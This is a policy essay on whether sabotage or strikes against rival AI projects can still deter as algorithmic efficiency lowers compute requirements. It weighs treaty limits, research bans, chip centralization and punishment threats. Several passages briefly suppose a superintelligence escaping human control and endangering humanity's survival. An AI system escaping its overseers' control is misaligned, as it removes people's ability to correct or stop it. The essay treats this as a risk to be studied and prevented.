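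After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, officials' estimates of the delay to its nuclear program differed severalfold. A preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years, probably closer to two. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months. Part of the disagreement was about what counted as recovery, since running a few centrifuges takes much less time than restoring a whole industry. Fighting resumed in 2026, so nobody will learn how long an undisturbed recovery would have taken.

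Inspectors also lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent. Most of the work of making bomb material had already gone into that stock, just as most of the work of a training run goes into the finished model. If the stock survived, Iran kept the benefit of that work even where it lost the centrifuges.

AI differs from uranium enrichment in three ways. A model's files are easy to copy, whereas a stock of uranium is in one place at a time and gets used up. Inspectors know what they are looking for because the amount of uranium a bomb needs is set by physics, but nobody knows how much compute ASI would take. Efficiency also improves faster in AI. Centrifuges brought one very large drop in the power and space that enrichment requires, and governments had decades to adjust. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a similar factor in two to four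 years.

Other differences favor denial. A bomb made with a hidden centrifuge plant still works if it comes years after rivals' bombs, but a hidden AI project that finishes years late may produce a system that its rivals have already surpassed. AI developers also depend on chips that very few factories can make, whereas Kemp argued that a determined state could make a basic centrifuge by itself.

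### Data centers in the Iran war

During the 2026 war with Iran, an Iranian Shahed drone struck an Amazon Web Services data center, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A single strike on a cloud provider is much smaller than a campaign against a country's training clusters, but it shows that a government at war will treat data centers as targets. Iran's military also publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the Gulf, including OpenAI's planned Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates.

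Investors did notice the war. By one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose 19-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modeled how the war might affect returns on a data center in the Emirates, which had ranked first among the ten countries they compared. In a short war, with a six-month construction delay, somewhat higher building costs and an annual insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the investment, returns fall to 1.7 percent below those in the United States. In a long war, with a one-year delay and twice the premium, returns fall to 7.8 percent below, and the Emirates drop to sixth place.

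These are modest losses for a site within range of enemy drones. They don't include the destruction of the chips, which make up most of a data center's cost, so they are weak evidence of what investors would do after repeated successful strikes. But they suggest that the threat of attack alone would not stop private companies from building.

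## Does a short delay still deter?

A short delay can deter a government that would lose its lead as a result, but it is a weak threat against one that expects to stay ahead anyway or thinks coming second would be a disaster. More efficient algorithms shorten the delay, but they help every project, so a state with few chips may regain its old capabilities and still be behind a rival with more chips.

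### Is a delay worse than giving up?

In *Refining MAIM*, written for MIRI, David Abecassis argues that sabotage would delay an AI project but probably couldn't stop it. Developers watch training runs closely and can restore an earlier copy of the model if someone tampers with it. Malware that destroys hardware would have to spread through many kinds of equipment, run by different companies, before anyone switched off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have affected.

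Abecassis has also seen American and Chinese teams sabotage each other in tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. The attacks slowed both sides but never halted AI development, though Abecassis says the sample is small.

A government will weigh the delay against what it hopes to win. Abecassis argues that a delay alone won't deter a government that believes the winner will dominate the world and the loser may not survive. The threat would have to include wider attacks, which would turn denial into punishment.

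Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND make a related argument, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state has little reason to halt its AI project to avoid an attack, because it loses the project whether it halts or is attacked.

This is easier to see as an inequality. Let *V* be the value of winning, *w* the chance of winning despite the threat, and *K* whatever an attack costs beyond what halting would cost. Racing is worthwhile if

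*w* × *V* > (1 − *w*) × *K*

The RAND argument is in effect that *K* is close to zero, in which case any chance of winning is enough reason to continue. Short delays weaken deterrence further, because a state that recovers from a strike in five months loses only those months and some hardware, whereas halting would mean giving up its project for as long as the halt lasted.

The inequality leaves out what a state gets in return for halting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that mutual deterrence slows both sides. A state that halts because of it therefore achieves a main aim of racing, slowing its adversary. Delaney thinks the United States could get most of what it wants in a world where it and China both remained major powers, so it could gain a lot from a settlement.

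Attitudes to risk also affect whether a short delay deters. Abecassis concedes that cautious leaders might turn down a gamble with a good expected value if failure looked likely enough. But a government might let its companies continue because it feared that any interference would ruin its chances of winning.

### The reply from MAIM's supporters

Hendrycks and Khoja argue, in effect, that *K* is well above zero. A state that wants to race has to protect its project, and whatever it spends on protection is unavailable for research, even if nobody attacks. Mild early sabotage is also a warning that worse may follow. If the state hardens its project anyway and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn how determined it is and can justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe any state would race whatever the consequences if it expected such a response.

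They add that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. If rivals threaten to attack only the most dangerous work, such as an intelligence recursion, the racing state has a reason to choose less risky methods.

The argument about warnings is reasonable, but a five-month delay is a serious warning only if the target believes the saboteur would escalate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the target would believe this, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

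Hendrycks and Khoja need deterrence to last only "for some years", but if each strike causes only a short delay, the attacker has to keep striking. In the earlier example of a project that still receives every chip it ordered and improves its methods 3× a year, the first strike delays it by about 5 months. If the attacker strikes again each time the project recovers, the second strike adds about 3 months and the third about 2, because the project has better methods and larger deliveries each time. Three successful attacks on a nuclear power would therefore delay the project by less than a year in total. A single strike would delay it by about two years if the attacker had also cut off new chips.

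### Comparing the setback with the lead

A government in a race cares about its rival's schedule as well as its own. A project with an eight-month lead is still three months ahead after a five-month setback, but four months behind after a twelve-month one. An eight-month lead is realistic, since NIST measured a gap of about that size between the best American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The next table applies the setbacks calculated earlier to a project that leads by eight months and then loses 90 percent of its compute.

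| Planned deliveries that arrive | Position if methods improve 3× a year | Position at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 months ahead | 4 months ahead |
| Half | level | 3 months ahead |
| A tenth | 6 months behind | 1 month behind |
| None | 17 months behind | 4 months behind |

Suppose the leader's government considers the four rows equally likely and counts only a clear lead as winning. If efficiency gains are 3× a year, its chance of winning is 25 percent, so by the inequality, the threatened attack has to impose an extra loss of more than a third of the prize's value to deter it. At 10× a year, the chance is 50 percent and the extra loss has to exceed the prize's full value, which triples the threshold.

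Retaliation changes the comparison. If each side destroys 90 percent of the other's compute and both recover equally fast, the leader stays in the lead. A strike changes the order only if

leader's setback − follower's setback > lead

A leader that can hit its rival's clusters in return is therefore harder to deter by threatening its lead. A country with no serious AI project of its own can't take the lead however long the delay is, so it would attack only to postpone the day when somebody else dominates it.

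A setback may also have to last longer than the measured lead for the follower to overtake the leader. Once the follower has matched the crippled leader's last model, it has nothing left to distill or copy and has to improve at the slower frontier rate. In the earlier example of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the lag was seven and a half months at a catch-up rate of 10× a year, but it would be 11 months at a frontier rate of 3×. A nine-month setback might therefore seem long enough but be too short.

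### How much is a few months worth?

Being first by a few months may not bring much power. Delaney notes that reaching ASI a week before China wouldn't automatically make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. Wildeford and Delaney think this gap might stay small, as it has so far, and that neither country would then have a strong reason to strike.

The MAIM supporter who commented on their essay agrees that a small gap weakens the incentive, but adds that a short gap in time can become a large gap in capability if progress accelerates. If methods improve 3× a year and training compute grows 4×, effective compute grows 12× a year, and five months of progress multiplies it by 2.8. If it grew 1,000× a year during an intelligence recursion, five months would multiply it by 18, so a short delay would be worth much more to the attacker.

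The delay would also be harder to impose in time. Mazarr argues that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack arrived could prevent the attack. A government that expected to finish quickly might therefore race in the hope of escaping the threat.

Mazarr, however, doubts there will be such a moment and expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Many of its benefits would take years to arrive, because scientists have to check discoveries and factories have to make things. If that is right, a lead of a few months is worth less, so *V* is smaller and there is less reason to strike.

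Preparation could reduce *V* further. In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller of RAND proposed in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States stop focusing on winning the race or slowing it. They would instead make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A country that could survive being second would gain less from racing and have less reason to fear a delay.

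Governments will have to act on their beliefs about what a strike would achieve. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about who would be ahead after the same strike. If the leader thought it would still be ahead and the follower thought it wouldn't, the follower's threat to strike would fail to deter the leader, and the follower might carry it out.

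### Do better methods favor the side with more compute?

Efficiency gains help both sides, and Pilz and colleagues offer a way to work out which benefits more. Suppose a capability takes 100 units of effective compute, and the leader has 50 while the follower has 5, so neither can reach it.

- After methods improve tenfold, the leader has 500 units of effective compute and the follower has 50. Only the leader has the capability.
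- After another tenfold improvement, the leader has 5,000 and the follower has 500. Both have the capability, but the leader can now reach others that take up to 5,000 units.

The access effect lets the follower reach capabilities the leader already has, and the performance effect lets the leader move to new ones. The leader has ten times the follower's effective compute throughout.

Whether that advantage lasts in practice depends on what extra compute still buys. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it buys less and less. They use a standard formula for a language model's loss:

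*L* = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

Here *C* is effective training compute. The first term shrinks as compute grows, but the loss never falls below 1.7. They compare a leader whose spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year with a developer whose budget never changes. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The gap in loss between their models widens for a little over three years and then narrows, because the leader has less and less room to improve. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the gap widens for about ten years.

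Some of the same researchers later found that the conclusion depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that if both sides' effective compute keeps growing exponentially, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of test questions a model gets right. On most measures without a ceiling, the gap persists or grows.

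The length of task a model can complete has no upper limit. Suppose the leader's model makes a mistake in 0.1 percent of a task's steps, and the follower's in 0.2 percent. The two are almost equally reliable on a single step, but the leader's model has an even chance of completing about 690 steps without a mistake, and the follower's only about 350. If better methods cut both error rates tenfold, the difference on a single step shrinks to 0.01 percentage points, but the leader's model then has an even chance of completing about 6,900 steps without a mistake, and the follower's about 3,500.

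The right measure depends on what the AI is for. A cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so extra compute no longer helps much against human players, but it can still help one chess program beat another. War and espionage are often closer to a match between two programs. If two countries' AI systems are attacking and defending the same networks, a slight advantage may be enough to win.

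Efficiency gains don't seem to have removed the advantage of scale so far. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explains most of the differences at the frontier. Among models in general, they attribute 14 to 18 percent of the differences to advantages specific to the developer, such as private methods and better data. In an early-2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that better methods make large training runs more rewarding. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving.

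Other evidence points toward convergence. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* compares the best models overall with the best ones priced at 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens (pieces of text), and finds that their scores on a general test moved much closer together. But the test has a maximum score, so the result doesn't show whether the gap would also close on open-ended work. A comparison by model size was inconclusive.

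These results suggest that efficiency gains undermine efforts to deny a country any particular capability much faster than they undermine efforts to keep it behind its rival. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how task length grows with effective compute implies that a country held to a tenth of its rival's compute would have models that handle tasks about a third as long as its rival's can. It would eventually reach each milestone, but it would stay behind as long as the shortage lasted and its rival kept advancing.

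### What scarce chips still limit

A country that can train a powerful model may still be unable to use it widely. Hendrycks and Khoja think the speed at which a state could develop and deploy new inventions would be a more important advantage of ASI than any particular weapon. Reaching that speed would take thousands of copies of the model working at once. If each copy needs 25 chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips can run 4,000 copies, but only 400 if an attack destroys 90% of the chips.

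Those copies also need time to reason. If a difficult problem takes ten times as much computation as an ordinary one, the 400 copies can solve only as many difficult problems as 40 copies could solve ordinary ones in the same time. Delaney suggests that China might be unable to compete even if it had the same models as the United States, because it has less compute to run them. Stealing a model would therefore make up for only part of the shortage.

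The limit loosens as inference gets cheaper. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses a price drop of 9× a year, the slowest of the estimates it drew on. *The Price of Progress* attributes a drop of about 3× a year to better algorithms alone. At that rate, after 2.1 years the surviving tenth of a cluster could run as many copies of today's model as the whole cluster can run now. A rival that kept all its chips would benefit from the same algorithms and could still run ten times as many.

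More efficient inference also lets a project run larger models. If inference takes a tenth as much compute, the same chips can run a model ten times the size, which developers would normally train with 100 times as much compute. A country short of chips can therefore soon run a few copies of its best model, but running enough copies to do the work of a large research staff remains difficult for longer.

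A limit on long reasoning is probably less serious than a limit on the number of copies. Fogelson and colleagues report that extra inference brings sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizons. Extra copies may be more useful if they do separate jobs, such as searching different networks for weaknesses. The paper leaves open how much a growing inference budget is worth when its owner uses it to do more tasks.

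An attacker would struggle to keep inference scarce, because even scattered chips can run copies of a model. The shortage depends on a country's total stock of chips and ends once enough new chips arrive.

### When one level of capability is dangerous in itself

Relative position matters much less if a capability is dangerous as soon as anyone has it, as with a model that helps people make biological weapons. Fogelson and colleagues point out that once a model can do that reliably, further improvement may add little to the danger. The extreme case is losing control of a superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues think could threaten humanity's survival.

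Even a short delay has some value. Pilz and colleagues want governments to build defenses in the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its spread to other developers. For instance, a leading model could find and fix software flaws before attackers used weaker models to exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues warn that some technologies, particularly in biology, may favor attackers so heavily that giving defenders better AI doesn't help enough.

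A strike on the leading project delays the first dangerous model at most until the next project builds one. If the leader is eight months ahead, a five-month setback delays that model by five months, but a twelve-month setback delays it by only eight because the second project gets there first. Any part of the setback beyond the lead adds no delay unless the attacker also stops the other projects. In a contest for position, however, a setback changes the order only if it is longer than the lead.

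As methods improve, smaller clusters become sufficient to train a dangerous model, so there are more projects to stop. Other groups may not need to train a model at all. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If that continued, anyone with enough chips to run such a model could have a dangerous capability about four months after a leading company first reached it.

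The shared danger of losing control of ASI mainly makes a threat to strike more believable, because a state that fears a catastrophe gains something from even a five-month delay. It doesn't make the delay any worse for the target. A government that thinks its own ASI might escape control already has a reason to stop. One that is confident of controlling it will still consider whether a strike would make it lose its lead.

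## Can denial be kept effective as compute requirements fall?

Governments could probably keep denial of compute effective for several years longer, but the measures that add the most time depend on rivals cooperating. Most proposed remedies create a margin of safety that efficiency gains then use up. Restricting research would slow the gains, but it is the hardest remedy to enforce, especially now that AI does some of the research.

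### Acting before the danger is evident

MAIM's supporters want states to act when a rival begins an intelligence recursion. In the essay for MIRI, Abecassis objects that this leaves almost no room for error and proposes much earlier red lines, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Outsiders can watch factories and large buildings more easily than they can judge what a new model can do.

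An early line also gives a margin, which lasts until better methods let a rival train the dangerous model without crossing the line. If that model initially needs a cluster ten times larger than the line allows, the margin lasts 2.1 years when methods improve 3× a year and one year when they improve 10× a year. A hundredfold margin lasts twice as long.

A line at 10,000 H100s would stop advanced AI development altogether, along with its benefits. It would also come late, because the largest data centers already hold many times that number. A state that drew this line would be telling its rival to give up something it has, which is usually harder than discouraging it from starting. The problem with a line at chip production is that the leading factories are in Taiwan and supply nearly everyone, including the state making the threat.

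Force would also be hard to justify. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. An earlier red line makes it more likely that the target is an ordinary business serving customers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted that doctrine after nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, whereas an early red line for AI would require norms to change similarly before anyone had seen the danger.

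Hendrycks and Khoja think inspections could eventually let states commit to earlier lines. Abecassis thinks it is circular to use threats of sabotage to obtain those inspections, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten unrelated assets instead, but Abecassis knows of no precedent for this and notes that governments have reason to resist blackmail.

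### Limits that fall over time

A treaty could limit the size of training runs and lower the limit as methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft of one for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100s would have to keep it at a declared, monitored site.

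The drafters set the limit low to leave room for error and for better training methods, because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be. People could keep using existing models, but could use at most 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

To keep the same capability out of reach, both the training limit and the cluster limit have to fall as fast as the compute requirement:

| Years after signing | Training limit at 3× a year | Training limit at 10× a year | Cluster limit at 3× | Cluster limit at 10× |
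|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^21 | 0.6 | 0.02 |

The cluster limit becomes unworkable first. At the start, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is slow enough to discourage cheating. With the limit still at 16, an equivalent run two years later would take 81 days if algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, or about a week at 10×. Keeping the two-year barrier would mean cutting the limit to a single chip after 2.5 years at 3×, or after 14 months at 10×. Monitoring would soon have to extend to consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong in any case.

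These dates are somewhat pessimistic because very small runs gain less from some methods. The margin built into the limits would also give governments some time before cheating became dangerous.

The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body lower a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. Ordinary progress is slow enough for this procedure, since the compute requirement falls only 9 percent in 30 days if efficiency improves 3× a year, and 17 percent if it improves 10×. A sudden breakthrough is harder to handle. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at 3× a year.

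Political pressure may also push compute limits up when denial requires lowering them. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari notes that the law has no formula for adjusting this figure, and that a group of experts recommended raising it to 10^26. Raising it makes sense for a regulator who wants to cover only the largest models, because training runs keep growing. But a treaty meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to lower its limit as algorithmic gains reduce the compute needed for that capability.

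### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a lasting limit on compute also requires a limit on research. Barnett agrees that governments would probably need some restrictions if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. The draft treaty would restrict four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, including better ways to select or generate data
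- methods for training across many sites, or for evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general capabilities. The technical body would decide which restricted work could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Governments could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work, or let anyone under their authority do it.

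Verification would begin with people. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in former AI laboratories. Whistleblowers could get asylum. Researchers could also be offered other work, much as an international center founded in 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects.

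Inspectors would also examine the code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP and allow only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. The technical body could also test the resulting models to see whether methods were improving despite the ban.

Experiments below the inspection threshold would go unexamined, and many important methods came from experiments that small. In Barnett's catalog, the Transformer and FlashAttention each took far less compute to develop than the threshold, although the Chinchilla research would have needed approval. The approved list would still keep an illicit method out of large monitored runs, but a hidden project could use it freely.

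Nobody has estimated how much progress such a ban would stop, but the benefit could be large. If the compute requirement would otherwise fall 3× a year, a hundredfold fall would take 4.2 years without a ban, 8.4 years with a ban that halved the speed of progress, and 42 years with one that stopped nine-tenths of progress. At 10× a year, the same fall would take two, four and 20 years respectively.

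The scope of the ban is a serious difficulty. An approach unlike today's might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, so Scher and colleagues would let the technical body extend the ban beyond current methods. That would make the ban harder to escape, but it would also bring more of computer science under supervision. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, far more than the few hundred whom inspectors would most want to watch.

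The ban would also end much of the openness that AI research has depended on. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They argue that uncontrolled ASI would be worse, because it might leave a few people with unrivaled power. That argument will persuade people who already think ASI is close, but it gives others little reason to accept the surveillance.

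Governments could cheat as well. Barnett warns that researchers might move to a country that refused to cooperate, and that states might not open classified programs to inspectors. A secret program could also use AI systems instead of recruiting researchers whose absence outsiders would notice.

AI systems that do AI research are the largest problem. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance the field much just by running. In October 2026, METR found that AI had already sped up Anthropic's work considerably. A ban on research by humans would now miss a growing share of the work unless inspectors also monitored what existing models were doing. That is much harder than spotting a large training run, because a small cluster can run a model and nobody can prove that every copy of its files is gone.

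### Keeping new methods secret

A state can also try to keep its new methods from a rival, without needing that rival's agreement. American law already offers some tools for this, which Scher and colleagues mention as precedents for their research ban. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Courts have never settled whether this automatic secrecy violates the right to free speech. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose or use an invention.

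How much secrecy would help depends on what leaks. Take a rival that, like DeepSeek, gets 12 of every 17 methods from outside. It has lost 90 percent of its compute and can't buy more, in a field where methods improve 3× a year:

- If every outside method reaches it at once, the setback is 2.1 years.
- If all of them arrive six months later than they used to, the setback grows by about four months.
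- If half of them never arrive, it is 3.2 years.
- If none arrive and the rival finds no substitutes, it is 7.1 years.

This treats every method as equally valuable, and the last case is unrealistic while security at AI companies is so lax. A method may also be simple enough for an employee to remember and explain to a new employer.

Keeping an algorithmic advance secret doesn't prevent others from discovering it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the encryption method now called RSA. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers in the United States found it independently four years later. Nobody has measured how quickly AI researchers rediscover one another's methods, but four years would be a very long time in AI, since several companies work on the same problems. A state also can't keep a method secret if others choose to publish it.

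Secrecy conflicts with MAIM, which works best when rivals can see into each other's projects. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should not want AI companies to have the highest level of cybersecurity, because vulnerability to spies and cyberattacks makes missile strikes less likely. If companies hid their methods well, a rival would have more trouble judging what a data center could do, and might attack out of fear. Secrecy is therefore more useful to a state trying to preserve a lead than to two states trying to deter each other.

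### Centralizing compute by agreement

States could instead agree to keep their chips in a few known places, even after AI no longer needs large clusters. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest inspections and a joint off-switch for when AI needs less compute. They also want states not to fortify their data centers, and compare this with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses and so stayed vulnerable to each other.

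The draft treaty would give countries 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it to a declared site. Inspectors might need to be able to reach each site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues expect this to strengthen deterrence by denial, since chips in a few declared places are easier to watch and disable.

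A government might accept the arrangement because it could keep using AI commercially and would have less reason to fear a secret project abroad. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would prefer mutual visibility to a race that each side treats as an emergency, and that the threat of sabotage could persuade reluctant states to join. The commenter who defended MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay adds that states could impose part of the arrangement without a treaty by threatening to sabotage any large underground data center as soon as a rival began building it. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other's inspectors intrusive access to their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

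Inspectors would still have to make sure that declared chips weren't training forbidden models. Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the connections between chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection can carry a model's answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups.

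This works only while 128 chips are too few to train anything dangerous. If a dangerous run needs 100,000 H100s today, the requirement has to fall 781-fold before 128 are enough. That would take 6.1 years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, or 2.9 years if it improves 10× a year.

More advanced checks may arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to measure their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Over those five and a half to eight years, a compute requirement falling 3× a year would shrink 420-fold to 6,600-fold. Until these chips are widespread, governments would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and simple limits on cables.

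Efficiency gains also leave rivals less time to act if a government seizes its declared chips and begins a forbidden run. Suppose the run would take six months when the treaty is signed. Two years later, the same chips could finish it in 20 days if efficiency improved 3× a year, or in less than two days at 10×. The draft gives a government five days to explain a suspicious activity, so at 10× a year the run could be over before the explanation was due, and rivals would have to be ready to act within hours.

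The commenter concedes that a state wanting to escape the arrangement would have attractive options, such as scattering or fortifying its chips, hiding its progress, or threatening all-out retaliation against any sabotage. That threat might protect a data center as well as burying it under a mountain would. Delaney warns that without reliable verification, each side would feel pressure to defect first.

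Under the draft, a country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters. Because this rule helps only if the country obeys it, Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, or moving important clusters to third countries that could confiscate them. A working switch would deny compute almost immediately, however little a project needed, but it could not shut off chips that a government had kept out of the declared sites.

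### Threatening punishment instead

If sabotage can't guarantee that a rival's AI project will fail, a state can threaten to hurt the rival in other ways. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang already include attacks on targets unrelated to AI at the top of their escalation ladder.

Punishment has one advantage as methods improve. Blowing up a power plant or cutting off trade hurts a country just as much whether its AI project needs 100,000 chips or 100. But the state making the threat still has to discover the project. A variant of the earlier inequality can show the effect, with *w* again the chance of winning and *V* its value. Let *d* be the chance that a rival discovers the project, and *P* the harm the rival then inflicts whether or not the project succeeds. If the state loses nothing else by racing, racing is worthwhile when

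*w* × *V* > *d* × *P*

To deter a country that has an even chance of winning and an even chance of being discovered, the punishment must do more harm than the prize is worth. If smaller clusters cut the chance of discovery to 10 percent, the harm must be more than five times the value of the prize. A hidden project would also be more likely to win, so the punishment would need to be even harsher. And a country that won might be strong enough to prevent the punishment.

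Threats of that size are dangerous and hard to believe. Abecassis notes that deterrence theorists often consider punishment more likely to escalate than denial. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If a cyberattack on a data center could risk nuclear retaliation, an attack on a country's wider economy would risk it more. China's leaders might prefer the chance of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, so the United States could doubt their threat.

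### Comparing the remedies

The next table shows roughly how much time each remedy could add. The figures come from the examples above, so they depend on the assumed margins and are not forecasts.

| Remedy | Years at 3× a year | Years at 10× a year | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line with a hundredfold margin | 4.2 | 2.0 | none in principle, but the rival has to believe that a state would use force early |
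| Falling limits, until the cluster limit reaches one chip | 2.5 | 1.2 | every country with many chips |
| Research ban that halves progress, over a hundredfold fall | 4.2 | 2.0 | every country with capable researchers |
| Secrecy that delays outside methods by six months | 0.3 | 0.3 | only from a state's own companies and researchers |
| Centralized chips in groups of 128 | 6.1 | 2.9 | every country with many chips, plus intrusive inspections |
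| Punishment | no fixed number | no fixed number | none, but the rival has to believe the threat |

Cooperation between the United States and China might not be enough. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another country would catch up within perhaps two years if both stopped. The two would therefore have to bring in or restrain nearly everyone else, and the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist, as its drafters admit.

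The years in the table can't simply be added together, because several remedies use the same margin and a research ban multiplies the time the others provide. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise triple each year, a ban that halved the pace of progress would keep centralized chips in groups of 128 safe for about 12 years instead of six.

How strict the research ban must be depends on how long denial must last. Hendrycks and Khoja need denial to last only "some years", which centralization might achieve by itself if methods improved 3× a year. Scher and colleagues want to be able to hold back ASI for decades. For centralization to last 20 years in the same example, efficiency could grow no more than 1.4× a year. To hold growth to that rate, a research ban would have to eliminate about 70 percent of the progress if methods would otherwise improve 3× a year, and about 86 percent if they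 would otherwise improve 10×.
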